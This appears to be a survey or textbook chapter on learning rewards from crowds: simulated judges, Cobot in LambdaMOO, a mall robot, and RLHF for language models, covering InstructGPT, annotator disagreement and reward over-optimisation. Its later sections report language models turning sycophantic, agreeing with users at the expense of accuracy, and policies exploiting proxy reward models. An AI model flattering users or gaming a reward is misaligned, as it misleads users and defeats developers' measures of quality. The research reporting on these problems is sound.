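The bridging rule only partly protects against false notes. It discounts errors that appeal to only one side, because the viewpoint factors account for that side's support. If both sides believe the same false claim, a note that repeats it can get a high intercept, and a language model trained on that score would learn to repeat the claim.

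## Experiments with simulated and live crowds

Researchers can test a rule for combining judges' answers with real people or with programs that imitate them. A simulated judge usually looks up the true scores of two behaviours and picks the better one most of the time, making mistakes at a rate the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter therefore knows which answers were right and can test many different crowds without paying anyone. With a live crowd, the experimenter can't set the error rate and often doesn't know the right answers.

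### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues simulated judges who compare short clips of a walking robot and have three kinds of flaw. First, each judge has a rationality β between 0.1 and 10, which multiplies the clips' total rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. If clip A's total is 1 higher than clip B's, a judge with a β of 0.1 picks A about 52% of the time, and a judge with a β of 10 nearly always does. Second, each judge has a discount factor between 0.98 and 1, which makes the start of a clip count for less. At 0.98, the first of a clip's 50 steps counts 37% as much as the last. Third, each judge makes accidental slips at a rate of up to 20%. With these settings, most judges had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study measured in people.

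The researchers drew 300 random crowds, 100 each of 7, 11 and 15 judges. They compared majority voting with the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML), which estimates how far to trust each judge from the pattern of agreement between them. SML made fewer errors than the majority in about 90% of the crowds, and in nearly all of them it was also more accurate than the best single judge. The gain over the majority was small, mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and about the same at all three sizes. It grew with the spread in the judges' error rates.

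A few percentage points of label accuracy can still matter if the agent uses the labels repeatedly. Chhan and colleagues trained agents on three simulated robotics tasks with labels from a crowd of 15, for which SML was about 4 points more accurate than majority vote. The agents earned more true reward with SML labels on all three tasks, and on two of them they came close to agents trained with perfect labels. With another crowd, for which the two rules were about equally accurate, the agents differed much less. The researchers think the benefit compounds, because a better reward model early on leads to better behaviour for the judges to compare. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two crowds and ten runs of each method, and the averages leave out the best two and worst two runs.

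The same weights can reveal a minority with a different goal. In another experiment, 11 of 15 judges preferred clips in which a hopping robot moved forward faster, and the other four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. The agent had trained on the average of the two goals. After 25,000 training steps, the SML weights of the two groups were clearly separate, with the dividing line near zero. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. By then, clips in which the robot moved faster were usually also the ones in which it jumped higher, so the two groups gave the same answers.

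A larger crowd of 150 judges, split 110 to 40, behaved the same way. At 25,000 steps, a clustering program found two groups without being given the number in advance. Merging the labels separately within each group gave an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. At 100,000 steps, the program found only one group.

A method of this kind detects disagreement only about the clips it has, so a minority can go unnoticed until the robot has to choose between speed and height. The position of the dividing line also matters, because the method treats a negatively weighted judge's choice as a vote against that choice, unless the developer notices the split and gives the minority its own reward.

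### Several trainers for Advise

In Crowd-PrefRL, the reward comes only from the crowd. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested crowd feedback as a supplement to a reward from the environment. It extends Advise, which assumes a single trainer of known consistency, to handle several trainers and estimate the consistency of each while the agent learns.

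After each episode, the program uses the agent's experience and the feedback so far to estimate how likely each action was to be the best one. It then asks the trainers about the actions with the most uncertain estimates. For example, if the tidying robot can move in four directions, a 0.25 probability that "left" is best is no better than chance, and the program's measure of uncertainty is at its maximum of 1. If the probability is 0.7, the measure falls to about 0.54, so the program would ask about a less certain action first. It uses the answers to update its estimates of the best actions and of the trainers' consistency together, since each depends on the other.

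The four simulated trainers had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the last was wrong more often than right. They compared the agent's actions with those of an expert policy that the researchers had trained on the same task. In the main medical test, the agent controlled insulin doses for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some preclinical trials. The table gives the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged over all 2,000 training episodes.

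| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. For the adolescent, feedback on random actions added 23.9 percentage points, and choosing the actions carefully added another 6.0. The tests covered three of the simulator's thirty patients, with five runs each.

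The results in games were more mixed. On a small version of Pac-Man, the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster, rose from 547 without feedback to 632 with random questions and 661 with selected ones. On Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering passengers, the figures were 201, 209 and 210, so selecting the questions made practically no difference. Erskine and colleagues suspected that this was because Taxi has many good routes, and an agent can be unsure which is best when the choice hardly matters. They checked this on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid safely. Selected questions scored 34.8 against 32.9 for random ones on an open map, and 26.4 against 19.1 on the map with the most unavoidable narrow passages. The pattern across the maps in between was not perfectly regular, but it broadly supports their explanation.

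Estimating consistency can also give worse results than knowing it beforehand. In a separate Pac-Man test, agents that assumed a consistency of 0.8 did badly when the true figure was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while agents that estimated it did well throughout. But the best result came when the trainer's consistency was 0.8 and the agent assumed that value. Developers who can measure judges' consistency beforehand, for example on questions with known answers, should therefore do so.

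I would not use the glucose figures to predict how well a crowd of people could help a patient, because the simulated trainers' answers all derive from a policy that had already learned the task. The experiment shows that the method can extract an expert's knowledge from four unreliable copies of it, but it does not show that one could find four people who have that knowledge.

### Judges who are systematically wrong

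A judge who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the program finds out. For instance, a viewer of the tidying robot might have confused the two buttons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gave each judge a trust value αₖ and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(R(A) − R(B))))

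If clip A's reward is 1 higher than clip B's, a judge with a trust value of 1 prefers clip A 73% of the time, a judge with a value of 0 chooses at random, and a judge with a value of −1 prefers clip A 27% of the time. The program learns the trust values along with the reward model, and it inverts the answers of judges with negative values. Unlike SML, the method does not need several judges to label the same pair, which makes it much cheaper.

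But the formula has a symmetry much like that of the agreement rates in the Dawid-Skene model. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, all the probabilities stay the same, so the data cannot rule out a reward model that has learned the exact opposite of the task. To deal with this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in all judges and a reward of zero for all clips, so that the first training step works much like a majority vote. Once the rewards lean toward the majority, judges who agree with the rewards gain trust and judges who oppose them lose it, which pushes the rewards further the same way.

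The test used synthetic preferences, with 200 runs for each crowd. In the table, "random start" means that the untrained model already gave the clips large, arbitrary differences in reward.

| Crowd of four | Correct direction, equal start | Correct direction, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

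In the bottom row, the equal start led to the wrong answer every time. The program treated the three reversed judges as reliable and inverted the reliable judge's judgements. The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, guessing and reversed judges in a crowd of ten. With an equal start, the program found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable judges outnumbered reversed ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. Judges who guessed had little effect except when the other two groups were nearly the same size.

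In the next tests, agents learned from three reliable judges and one whose answers were always reversed. On a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, the agent trained with trust values succeeded about 85% of the time, while an agent trained directly on the true reward succeeded every time. PEBBLE, the same learning system without trust values, hardly ever succeeded. A rival method that filters out suspicious answers succeeded about half as often as the trust method. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the rivals were built for scattered errors, not for a judge whose answers are always reversed. The gap narrowed when the fourth judge guessed instead.

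In the oddest result, from a walking task with five judges, an agent trained with two reliable judges and three who guessed scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one of the guessers with a reversed judge raised the score to 533. Three of the four such swaps helped at 500 comparisons, and the average gain across all four was 98 points, but the advantage had faded by 3,000 comparisons. With only five runs per mixture, the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction makes sense because an inverted answer is useful, unlike a guess.

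The method gets much less use out of a judge whose answers are reversed only part of the time. When the researchers made one judge answer wrongly at random in a quarter or half of cases, that judge's trust value ended near zero or slightly above it, and the program mostly ignored the judge. Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method treats a judge who applies a different standard as wrong.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

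These simulated judges have the same error rates on the ten-thousandth clip as on the first, and they answer every query. The score they judge by never changes. They don't tire, lose interest in a robot that keeps repeating the same trick, or talk to each other.

Chhan and colleagues' judges also share few mistakes. They find the same close pairs difficult, and most of them undervalue the start of a clip, but they make accidental slips independently. Because their errors are mostly independent, the experiment cannot show how soon extra judges would stop helping in a real crowd.

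The simulations also tend to assume the theory they are testing. Chhan and colleagues' simulated judges choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from discounting and slips, and the reward model assumes the same formula. In Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests, the learner knows the general form of the true reward. This is a sensible way to check that an algorithm can recover the true reward when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that people choose in this way.

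An experimenter could program boredom and shared bias into simulated judges, but would first need to study a live crowd to find out how quickly people get bored and which mistakes they share.

### Cobot

The fullest account of reinforcement learning from a live crowd, and one of the oldest, is *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues. It describes a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990 where users move between rooms, chat, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty users. At first it only responded to people, for example by telling them whom they talked to most. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, the researchers let it act on its own initiative and learn from the users' reactions.

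Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, or comment on the mood of the room. Four other actions raised a topic from sport or politics, and the last two started a "roll call". This was a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of the Monica Lewinsky affair, and everyone who shares it joins in.

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. The program credited each reaction to the latest of the nine actions. Cobot still answered questions as before, so a user who hugged it for a good answer also unintentionally rewarded the last topic it had raised.

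#### Who gave the feedback

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, or one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, about 5%, drew any reward or punishment. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so on 20 actions or fewer, and 15 on 50 or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions. Another, User S, gave it on 69.

Isbell and colleagues expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training, and did not want them to control Cobot. They therefore learned a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone. They then used Shelton's method to mix the policies of whoever was in the room. User M's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time. A user with no preferences would have a policy that chose one 22% of the time, because two of the nine actions are roll calls. If the policies were weighted equally, Cobot would start a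 roll call 61% of the time with User M and one such user present, and 29% with User M and ten of them. With one shared policy, User M's 594 rewards and punishments would have influenced Cobot's behaviour even when User M was away.

A shared policy would also have had to learn from scratch that it matters who is present, with around 250 users and fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. Separate policies let users see quickly that their training had some effect, and without that they would have stopped giving feedback.

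#### What Cobot learned

Cobot learned almost nothing for most users. Its policies for them still chose all nine actions about equally often, because these users had given too little feedback or had no consistent preference. It learned more from a small group of regular trainers. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For both User M and User S, the policy ranked the nine actions in almost the same order as the average rewards each user had given. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these users' preferences when they entered the room and shifted back when they left.

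This is good evidence that Cobot learned what these two people had rewarded, but weaker evidence that they enjoyed the result, because the same rewards were used to train the policy and to check it.

Some users' preferences depended on the situation. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes one user (User O) who particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated an old one. Another (User P) followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences from those that applied in the Living Room. A simulated judge that gave each action one fixed score would show neither pattern.

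#### Why the reward fell

In most reinforcement learning experiments, a rising average reward is the sign that the agent is learning, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues argue that once Cobot behaved as users wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the odd mistake. On this account, the fall was not due to growing dissatisfaction.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that at the start 22% of Cobot's actions are roll calls, and a user who loves them gives one point to 30% of them. The average reward is 0.066 per action. Later, 99% of the actions are roll calls, but the user rewards only 5% of them. The average reward falls by a quarter, to about 0.05, even though Cobot has learned the user's wishes almost perfectly.

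The logs partly support this. Total feedback, including both rewards and punishments, fell along with the average reward, so users had not simply replaced rewards with punishments. Users M and S gave less feedback over the months, although Cobot was by then doing what they had trained it to do.

But the logs don't show why users were silent, and a bored user can leave the same record as a contented one. Isbell and colleagues give another explanation for the silence. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. LambdaMOO also let users mute any object, so some of the silence may have come from people who no longer saw what Cobot did. Nobody could rerun the five months with the same community to find out which explanation mattered more. The researchers concluded that average reward is a poor measure of success in such a setting.

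Users also had reasons to interact with Cobot other than judging its actions. Before the learning experiment began, Cobot had started publishing a list of its favourite "playmates", based on who interacted with it most, and users competed to move up the list. If this competition continued into 2000, a user who hugged Cobot to overtake a rival would also have rewarded its last action.

### Crowdworkers and Instagram users

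Cobot's judges were volunteers who happened to be in the room. Paid workers are easier to direct, and de la Cruz, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Integrating Real-Time Crowd Advice with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they could follow a game of Pac-Man closely enough to be useful. The workers could accurately identify poor moves and could also say which move would have been better, which gives a learning agent more information than just "wrong". The study did not train an agent on these judgements, so it does not show whether they improve learning.

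*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) worked at a larger scale, combining a labelling platform with crowdsourced judgements of more than 15 million steps of behaviour across over 30 tasks. Agents trained on these labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. However, the crowd judged behaviour recorded beforehand, so it did not see an agent change in response to its verdicts. Cobot's rewards were so hard to interpret because its users did see such changes.

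*Socially Situated Artificial Intelligence Enables Learning from Human Interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that asked people on Instagram questions about their photographs. These people had not agreed to help. The agent's reward depended on how they responded, so it had to learn both which questions strangers were willing to answer and which answers would improve its ability to recognise what was in an image.

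Over eight months, the Instagram agent interacted with 236,000 people, and its performance at recognising new visual information improved by 112%. In a controlled field experiment, it did 25.6% better than an agent that used active learning, which picks the most informative questions and assumes that someone will answer them. Erskine and colleagues' method picks its questions similarly, and its simulated trainers always answer. The Instagram result suggests that this assumption measurably reduces performance when people are free to ignore the questions.

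Unlike Cobot's makers, Krishna and colleagues could measure success without relying on the crowd's goodwill, by how well their agent recognised images. If people had grown tired of the agent and its reward had fallen, the researchers could still have checked whether its image recognition had got worse.

### A robot in a shopping mall

Even when a crowd cooperates, the developer has to decide what counts as success. In *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), Song, Okafuji and colleagues put a 28-centimetre talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give directions and chat. The robot chose among six ways of speaking, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It learned separately from three rewards, each worth 1 for success and 0 for failure, over about 480 conversations per reward.

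One reward came from the visitors, who rated the conversation on a tablet. A score of 6 or 7 out of 7 counted as success, because earlier studies had shown that most people give at least a 5. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched by video and decided by majority vote whether the conversation had met a fixed criterion. One criterion was that the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks, and the other was that the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

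The robot used Thompson sampling to learn which way of speaking worked best. For each way of speaking, the program keeps a range of plausible success rates, which narrows as results come in. Before each conversation, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the way of speaking with the highest drawn rate. It therefore often picks options that have done well, but still occasionally tries those with little evidence.

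| Reward | Who decided | Chosen most often | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 or 7 | The visitor | Normal speed, detailed (50.0%) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| Farewell or thanks | Three researchers | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| At least two turns each | Three researchers | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

Fast, detailed speech showed the clearest contrast between the two rewards. It had the highest success rate for keeping people talking, but none of its eight conversations under the farewell reward led to a proper goodbye. Eight is a small sample, but if the true success rate had been 38%, about the same as the better options, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been only about 2%. A developer who used the number of turns to measure whether a conversation was well-rounded would have picked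 a style that people may walk away from.

Other differences in the table are too small to support conclusions. For the two-turn reward, slow concise speech succeeded 59.6% of the time, almost the same as the winning style. When visitors' ratings were the reward, detailed speech at normal speed led for the first half of the experiment and concise speech overtook it later. Song and colleagues also ran the conditions on two floors and at different times, so each reward came from a different set of shoppers. They had planned a comparison with a robot that chose its speaking style at random, but judged it unfair because most of that robot's conversations took place on holidays, when the visitors were different.

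The study shows that the same robot, using the same learning algorithm, can come to favour different behaviour depending on which reaction its developer chooses to reward. It doesn't settle whether visitors or outside observers make better judges, because the visitors said how satisfied they were, while the observers checked for a goodbye or counted turns.

The surroundings also affected the reactions. When bystanders were near the robot, detailed speech at normal speed and concise speech at high speed did worse on the two-turn reward than slow concise speech. The researchers tested many such combinations, so some of their findings could be due to chance. Even so, a success rate averaged over quiet and crowded hours may not match the actual rate in either.

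### Where live crowds broke the assumptions

Crowd-PrefRL needs every judge to label every pair, but Cobot's users reacted to one action in twenty, and most of them reacted to no more than 20 actions in five months. Even with an answer key, 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a judge's reliability. If 14 are right, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the judge could be close to guessing or right 90% of the time. Without an answer key, the estimate is worse. Methods that learn which judges to trust would have had some useful data on Cobot's 15 most active users and very little on the other 239.

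The simulations also assume that answers go missing at random, if they allow for missing answers at all. For Cobot, the chance of an answer depended on how well it was doing. Contented users went quiet, and bored ones probably did too. A program that learns only from the answers it gets would learn more and more from newcomers and people with complaints, and collecting more data would not correct this.

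Changing taste causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a user rewards every roll call in May and, after hearing hundreds of them, punishes every one in September. The user's answers would contradict each other about half the time, so a method that gives each judge a single trust value would set that value near zero, as Hosseini and colleagues' program did with judges whose answers were reversed at random. But the user was clear in both months, and the mistake is averaging over the whole period. A rule that gave recent answers more weight might have followed the change. Song and colleagues describe a forgetting factor that would do this for their robot, though they report their results without it.

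Simulated crowds also come with a true score, so an experimenter can measure which aggregation rule is right more often. Nobody had a true score for a pleasant remark in the Living Room or a good conversation in the mall. Isbell and colleagues could check whether Cobot did what User M rewarded, and Song and colleagues could check which way of speaking led to more goodbyes, but they had to judge for themselves whether those results meant the behaviour was better. The Instagram agent is the exception, because image recognition has right answers.

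People do not always do worse than simulated judges, as the kitchen experiment with HuGE showed. A simulated judge can be too good in some respects and too simple in others, and the experimenter may not know in advance which matters more.

A simulation could base its crowd's participation on Cobot's logs, just as Chhan and colleagues took their error rates from a study of real people. Of the 254 simulated judges, 218 would answer 20 times or fewer and one would answer 594 times, and all of them would answer less often as the agent improved. None of the three simulation studies tested its method on such a crowd.

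## Paid annotators and the training of language models

Cobot's users could choose whether to react, and most rarely did. Companies that train language models avoid this problem by hiring people, called annotators or labelers, to judge answers. RLHF for language models is still a form of crowd reward, because the reward comes from many people's judgements, but the developer chooses the people, the questions and the instructions on what to look for.

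### How forty contractors trained InstructGPT

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained the model in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote their own answers to prompts, which came partly from the contractors themselves and partly from users of an earlier model. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
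2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to raise the scores. No person judged these answers.

The language model is the agent here, a whole answer counts as one action, and the reward comes once, at the end of the answer.

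The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned about this kind of test in 2019. If the same annotators train and grade a model, a good grade shows that the model suits them, but not that their judgements capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues partly met this objection by also asking contractors who had produced no training data, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Some evidence did not depend on preferences. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

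InstructGPT had no separate rule for combining annotators' judgements. Annotation projects often send each comparison to only one person, so there are no votes to count, and the judgements are combined when the reward model is fitted to them. As the proof about Borda count showed, this amounts to using a voting rule, although nobody chose it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of their contractors and researchers rather than human values in general.

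### The training objective

In the third step, the policy π tries to maximise

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the reward model r̂'s score for answer y to prompt x, averaged over the prompts and the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is 0 when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy more often produces answers that the starting model would rarely produce.

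Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.85, the gap that corresponds to a vote of seven to three. A policy that gives A 90% of the time earns 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 more reward on average, and its divergence from the starting model is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The penalty is β times this divergence, so it is smaller than the gain when β is 0.1 (0.037) but larger when β is 1 (0.37).

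The penalty is there because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers are guesses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, formulate the same aim as maximising the average score while keeping the divergence below a limit K, instead of penalising it.

The penalty doesn't preserve all of the starting model's abilities. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict ordinary text.

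### How often annotators agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the classic figures for agreement between annotators. Labelers chose the better of two summaries, and two labelers picked the same one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from problems that discussion can fix, such as an overlooked error, although people may also simply give way to each other.

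Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each pair of summaries has a right answer and people make mistakes independently, two equally reliable judges who agree 72% of the time are each right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such judges would agree with a fourth about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. But the numbers would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair.

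More recently, researchers have studied whether annotators agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets for such contradictions. In one of them, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. There were 281 cases where one person had rated both prompts in a pair, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

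The second dataset, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot answers. It included 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both, and in 136 pairs (20%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of the 44 contradictions to non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. They classed another 32% as preferences that people constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only the contradictions, so they don't mean that most ratings lack a real opinion.

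In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but the new verdicts were not necessarily better. Somebody who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to contradict themselves, so part of the difference may come from how people use the scale. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

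### Why they disagree, and who they are

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear tasks or different tastes in style, rather than random error. Standard reward models did not account for this.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes of disagreement among annotators into those that come from the material, the task and the annotator. It adds that these causes can interact, for instance when different groups of people read an ambiguous sentence differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

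Hiring experts does not necessarily reduce disagreement among annotators. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who judged AI systems' answers on mental health disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies. A developer can resolve disagreement caused by an unclear instruction by rewriting it, but when annotators follow different philosophies, the developer has to choose between them or find a way to serve both.

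The choice of annotators can affect the trained model as well as the labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that a model's behaviour can change with the annotators' demographic make-up, the rating scale and the way the developer handles disagreement. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent annotators were, so it seems a developer can't get steadier answers just by recruiting a certain kind of person.

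### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that longer answers look more helpful and recommends controlling for length. It also warns that annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking or expert labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also lists length bias among the method's unexpected problems. These warnings do not establish how strong the two biases are in current data.

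The evidence about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy, is much better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the earlier view, which comes from Sharma and colleagues in 2024. They found that in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and concluded that human preferences were part of the reason models trained with RLHF are sycophantic.

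Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and separated deserved agreement with the user from undeserved agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 6. In a separate check on 299 answers, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

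| Dataset | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had made the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both answers most often agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. The datasets differ in their judges, instructions and prompts, and any of these could explain the difference. Chatbot Arena's two answers also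 usually come from different models, so the one that agreed more with the user may have been better in other ways.

Training can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the model. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If agreeableness were the only difference between two answers, the reward gap would be ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. The best policy with β at 0.1 would then give the agreeable answer about 97% of the time, even if the starting model gave both equally often. Real answers differ in many ways, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

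*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how bias in comparisons passes into the reward and then into the policy, and notes that earlier evidence for this was mostly observational. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Shapira and Benade showed that the bias in the comparisons determines whether a model becomes more or less sycophantic. Annotators who consistently marked down undeserved agreement would therefore train a model to avoid it.

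Some sycophancy also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, and undeserved agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. This step involved no reward, so better annotation alone might not remove the effect.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score until the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. It is hard to measure with people because they would have to keep judging new answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then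 optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the policy's answers with the gold model.

They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves for the gold score are

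best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. This β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, the gain has fallen back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually.

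Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the results afterwards. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both have the same variance. Then only half of the advantage of high-scoring answers comes from quality, and the rest is random error. But with errors like these, true quality would still rise whenever the proxy score did. The gold score fell instead, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The policy may, for example, have found kinds of answers that the proxy badly misjudged.

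Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and worked much like stopping the training early. The researchers caution that this may depend on their set-up.

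The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

Extra comparisons bring diminishing gains because learning from them resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of M draws from a bell curve improves only with √(ln M). Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(ln M) by about 12%. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula also implies that the optimisation budget should grow with ln M, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

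The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the experiments, and it held when the labels contained random errors. Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Work cited by Aouad and colleagues found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

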